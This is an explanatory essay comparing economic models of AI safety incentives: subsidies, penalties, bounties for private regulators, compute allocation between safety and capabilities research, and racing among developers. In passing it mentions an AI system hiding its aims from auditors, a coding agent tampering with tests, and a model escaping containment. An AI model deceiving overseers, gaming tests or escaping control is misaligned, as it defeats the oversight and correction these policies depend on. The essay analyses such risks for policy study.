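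The auditor has to predict how safe a company will be after it receives the subsidy. Choosing the company with the best record is not enough, because that company might become less safe once it has the money, and its rivals might become more reckless. If every company can qualify, a company's best response to a rival's discount may be to earn the same one.

Companies might even want the penalty. Suppose two companies each decide whether to be careful, and earn the following amounts in millions of dollars.

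| | Rival is careful | Rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 5 | 0 |
| Company cuts corners | 7 | 2 |

Cutting corners pays 2 million more whatever the rival does, so both companies do it and earn 2 million each. A penalty of 1 million doesn't change their choice and leaves each with only 1 million. With a penalty of 3 million, being careful pays more whatever the rival does, so both companies are careful, neither pays the penalty, and each earns 5 million. They are better off with the larger penalty than with the smaller one or none. Paying each certified company 3 million would also make both careful, at a public cost of 6 million. Tsoy finds a similar trade-off in the supply chain, where fines raise safety investment but lower profits, while subsidies raise both but require public money.

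All of this assumes that the auditor can measure safety. If a company can pass the test without being safe, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests but exceeded the limits on the road, the certified discount becomes a general discount that also makes a dangerous company's performance research cheaper.

### Rewards and punishments between rivals

Developers can also reward or punish one another. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) models two developers who race over many rounds and either take precautions or skip them. Skipping precautions makes a developer *s* times as fast, but carries a probability *r* of a disaster that destroys everything the developer has earned.

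If both skip precautions, they reach the prize s times as fast and keep it with probability 1 − r. Both would therefore do better with precautions if

(1 − r) × s < 1.

If s is 1.5, this holds whenever the risk is above 33 percent. But a developer that skips precautions while its rival takes them wins the whole prize instead of half, which makes carelessness far more attractive. Developers in the model copy whatever has worked for others, and carefulness spreads reliably only if

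(1 − r) × 3s < 1,

or when the risk is above 78 percent. Between 33 and 78 percent, the developers would both gain from being careful but tend to end up careless.

A careful developer can punish a careless one by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to work with it, which slows both. It can reward another careful developer with knowledge or staff, which slows the giver and speeds up the receiver. Punishment usually reduces carelessness more than reward does, and can work even when it slows the punisher as much as the target. Rewards need to speed up the receiver by more than they slow the giver. If each of two careful developers gives up 1.5 units of speed and gains 3 from the other's help, both move at 2.5 instead of 1. Rewarding developers can then compete with careless ones at any risk above 44 percent. Few developers keep giving rewards for long, because they do better by being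 careful and accepting help without returning it, but those that give rewards help careful developers displace careless ones in the meantime.

Jensen and colleagues describe this work as a comparison of government taxes and subsidies, but the model contains no government. The lessons may still carry over, because a government could slow or help developers without any developer giving up speed to do it.

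Han and colleagues warn that strong punishment can also stop developers from taking risks worth taking, and conclude that rewards are safer when nobody yet knows how dangerous a technology is. That advice suits a technology whose failures ruin only the company that caused them. In their model, at a 30 percent risk of disaster, two careless developers with a speed of 1.5 do 5 percent better on average than two careful ones (0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05), so carelessness counts as the better outcome. If the disaster also killed people outside the race, a 5 percent gain for the developers would not justify the risk.

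### Paying private regulators

Someone has to find violations before they can be penalized. Under one proposal, governments would set safety targets and require AI companies to hire licensed private regulators, which would compete to develop better ways of checking compliance. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) examines how governments should pay these regulators.

Each regulator in the model decides whether to be thorough. A thorough regulator spends 1 unit more than a careless one and has a 60 percent chance of catching an unsafe company, which it then slows to half the speed of a safe one. A careless regulator catches no unsafe companies. Companies see which kind of regulator they have before they decide how to behave.

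Bova and colleagues find that companies don't stay safe when the government pays regulators a bounty of 1.2 units for each violation they catch. A thorough regulator deters violations, so it spends 1 unit, has nothing to report and earns nothing. Regulators learn to be careless, and companies become unsafe again.

The government could instead pay every regulator 1.2 units and take the money back if it later discovers a violation that the regulator missed. Bova and colleagues call this a vigilant incentive. The table shows each regulator's profit.

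| Payment and companies' behaviour | Thorough regulator | Careless regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Bounty; companies are safe only under a thorough regulator | −1 | 0 |
| Vigilant payment; companies are safe only under a thorough regulator | 0.2 | 0 |
| Vigilant payment; companies are always safe | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Vigilant payment; companies are never safe | −0.57 | 0 |

The vigilant payment works when it covers the extra cost of being thorough and companies respond to the quality of the regulator. It works less well when companies are always safe, because regulators become complacent. If companies are never safe, even a thorough regulator misses too many violations to keep its money, so the payment would have to be about 2.8 units to make the effort worthwhile. Bova and colleagues advise against paying that much unless a disaster would greatly harm outsiders, because it would also fund strict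 policing of low-risk work.

The government has to discover the missed violations eventually, which it could do if a company had falsified its test records. But if an AI system hides its aims, the first proof that the regulator missed something might be a disaster, and by then taking back a payment would hardly matter. The theoretical model also has 50 companies and 50 regulators that learn by copying one another, whereas in reality a handful of developers dominate the frontier and employ people to plan ahead.

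### Whether customers or capabilities research should give up the computing

A company that does more safety research, whatever its motive, has to take the chips from customers or from capabilities research. Gan compares these two options over an 18-month "takeoff", in which AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. At full speed, the developer uses 50 percent of its computing for capabilities research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent.

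Safety research builds up knowledge that makes every later model less dangerous. Compared with its usual speed, the developer learns at the rate

½ + ½ × √(safety share / 5%).

Half of the usual learning therefore needs no dedicated computing, and raising the safety share from 5 to 20 percent makes learning only 50 percent faster.

A developer could do more safety research if customers gave up 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would have received during the takeoff. Spreading the extra research evenly would raise the share of computing used for safety to 14.8 percent and lower the chance of catastrophe to 58 percent. Doing most of it early would lower the chance to 51 percent for the same loss to customers. The best plan starts with more than a third of computing in safety and returns to 5 percent by the middle of the capability scale. Safety knowledge gained early protects against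 all the danger still to come, and customers lose less early on because the models are weaker and there are fewer chips.

Taking the computing from capabilities research delays new models, but the same amount of safety research then reduces the danger by 25 percent more. The delay also makes customers wait longer for the chips that capabilities research will no longer need after the takeoff. Gan finds that, at this budget, taking the computing from customers is cheaper if they could use all those chips immediately, but that capabilities research should contribute too if they could use none of them.

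If capabilities research takes up more than 64 percent of a developer's computing, the developer also gives up less by taking computing from that research than from customers, however much customers can use. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, and Gan concludes that a company in that position should slow its capabilities research. But the 73 percent includes free users and the company's own use of its models, so the research share could be below 64 percent.

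Gan also considers a regulator that must fix the shares before anyone knows how well safety research works. Not knowing this matters little in the ten scenarios where safety research doesn't advance capabilities. The best fixed rule there comes within 0.28 percentage points of the catastrophe probability that a fully informed regulator could achieve with a similar rule. When safety research does advance capabilities, the gap can reach 5.9 points at the 11.5 percent budget. Better models then arrive sooner and customers lose less than expected, so the regulator could have required more safety research within the same budget but didn't know it. In this model, knowing whether safety research also advances capabilities is therefore more useful than knowing how productive it is.

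### When every company has to do more safety research

The allocation model covers a single developer and includes rivals only as a limit on how far it can fall behind. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers in the same takeoff. A catastrophe at any of them ruins all three, and arriving a year ahead of a rival multiplies a developer's odds of winning the main commercial prize by 2.5.

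A developer accepts another month of delay only if the month removes enough danger. The minimum reduction in the model's measure of danger is

N × r + k × (N − 1) × w,

where N is the number of developers, r is the monthly discount rate, k is how much a month's lead improves the odds, and w is the prize's share of everything at stake. With three developers, a discount rate of 0.25 percent, a k of 7.5 percent and a w of one half, this comes to about 8.3 percent a month. A common rule that slowed everybody equally would let no one get ahead, and the industry would accept a month's delay for a reduction of just 0.25 percent.

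Extra safety research doesn't remove the incentive to race. In the model, if every developer has to raise safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its computing, each also raises capabilities research from 50 to 75 percent, leaving no computing for customers. The chance of catastrophe falls only from 75 to 53.6 percent. Developers stop serving customers because they earn nothing from them in the model, which surely exaggerates the response. The AI Futures Project's plan would prevent this shift by reserving 70 percent of the computing for customers.

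The effect of better safety research is more believable. If safety research became 25 percent more productive and developers kept to their old speed, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent. Because developers respond by racing faster, it falls only to 66 percent. Across the improvements of 25 to 100 percent that Gan tested, faster racing cancels 26 to 34 percent of the reduction in risk. On these numbers, a subsidy that improved alignment methods would still be well worth having, but a government that ignored the race would overestimate its value.

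One developer's restraint reduces the risk much less than a common rule does. When one of the three developers almost stops its capabilities research, the other two cut the share of computing they devote to it from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls to 57 percent. If all three almost stopped, the risk would fall to 6 percent, but the takeoff would last 69 months, which few governments or investors would accept. If the delay is limited to a year, the best common rule leaves the risk at 47 percent.

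In September 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia and five AI developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary and sets no limit on speed, so Gan expects the race to continue at the same speed, though the audits could lower the risk if they led to more or better safety research.

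Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) offers a more hopeful model, with no government involved. Two firms can change speed at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. In one pattern they study, the leader races to a certain distance beyond what safety research can handle, then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up. A firm that is behind always races, and firms that are level both pause unless they have already gone too far beyond the safe level. If a subsidy made safety research advance faster, the leader could presumably end its pause sooner, so part of the public's benefit would be earlier AI instead of safer AI.

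### When outside money replaces a company's own effort

Outside funding can also replace money a company would have spent itself. Suppose a developer plans to spend $10 million on defences against jailbreaks, and a foundation gives a university $5 million to do and publish similar research. If the developer then cuts its own budget by $3 million, the grant has added only $2 million of research, and each added dollar has cost the foundation $2.50. If the developer moves the $3 million to capabilities research, the foundation has also helped speed up the race. None of this would appear in the university's accounts, because the university did the work it promised.

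Grants are most likely to displace companies' own spending where customers or regulators already give companies a reason to act. A developer that needs a reliable coding agent will fix one that tampers with tests, whether or not a grant pays for part of the research. It is much less likely to have a budget for alignment theory or for ways of verifying an international treaty, so grants for those would displace little company spending. Outside research can also increase a company's spending if it produces a method that the company then pays to develop and use.

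Preventing accidents could also reduce companies' own safety efforts, though less directly. After the breach at Hugging Face, OpenAI slowed its training and accepted the cost of a new monitoring system. If outside researchers had prevented the breach, OpenAI might not have done either. Safety work that only removes small, visible failures may therefore leave companies and governments less worried than they should be, so they may spend less on safety.

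That is a good reason for funders to favour problems that companies neglect, but it doesn't justify leaving a known fault unfixed. Nobody can guarantee that the next accident will be small, and the people it harms will not have agreed to serve as a warning. If a model is capable enough to escape containment permanently, its developers might not get a second chance.

### The assumptions behind the models, and how to test them

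Much of the disagreement between the models comes from what they assume about disasters and about what companies can do.

| Model | Who loses from a disaster | What the companies or regulator can choose | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Every company in the race | How much computing to buy and how to split it, once | How much harder safety gets as performance rises |
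| Han and colleagues | The careless company | Whether to take precautions, copying what has worked | Outsiders suffer no harm |
| Bova and colleagues | The careless company | Whether to be safe, after seeing the regulator | The government eventually finds missed violations |
| Gan, one developer | Everyone | A regulator sets the shares of computing | The danger ends with the takeoff |
| Gan, three developers | Every company in the race | One research share for the whole race | A lead is very valuable |
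| *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | Both firms | Speed, at every moment | Firms can respond to each other's progress |

Some of these assumptions strongly affect the results. If danger continues after the takeoff, one of Gan's scenarios has a 99 percent chance of catastrophe even under the best fixed rule. Gan also set the value of a lead so that the three developers would put half their computing into capabilities research. The model therefore can't be used to explain why they race that hard, and is more useful for studying what happens if they do. When Gan starts from a 25 percent risk instead of 75, a developer will accept another month's delay for a risk reduction of 1.7 percent, about a fifth of the reduction needed in the 75 percent case.

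Developers could do a lot to settle the value of θ by publishing how much safety computing each new model needs to keep its failure rate steady. In the model of Jensen and colleagues, with both exponents at 0.5, a developer that uses ten times as much computing for performance would need 100 times as much safety computing if θ is 2, but only about three times as much if θ is 0.5. If the safety computing needed consistently grew faster than the computing used for performance, cheaper chips would be bad for safety. Developers can only publish these figures for failures they know how to measure.

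The next long pause by a leading developer would help show which model of the race is most accurate. Gan's three-developer model predicts that rivals will slow down somewhat. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a trailing firm continues at full speed, and Jensen and colleagues would expect it to cut its safety work as well. OpenAI's two-week pause in August 2026 was too short to settle this, although Anthropic's decision not to slow down fits Gan's prediction least well.

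A cheap new alignment method would provide another test. If developers that adopted it shortened their safety testing or moved more computing into capabilities research, they would offset part of the safety gain, as Gan predicts. To measure displacement, researchers would need each developer's safety budget by topic, before and after a large outside grant. If spending fell on the topics the grant covered and held steady on the others, the grant probably replaced some of the company's own work. Anthropic has published a safety share for a single week in July 2026, but without the breakdown by topic that this comparison requires.
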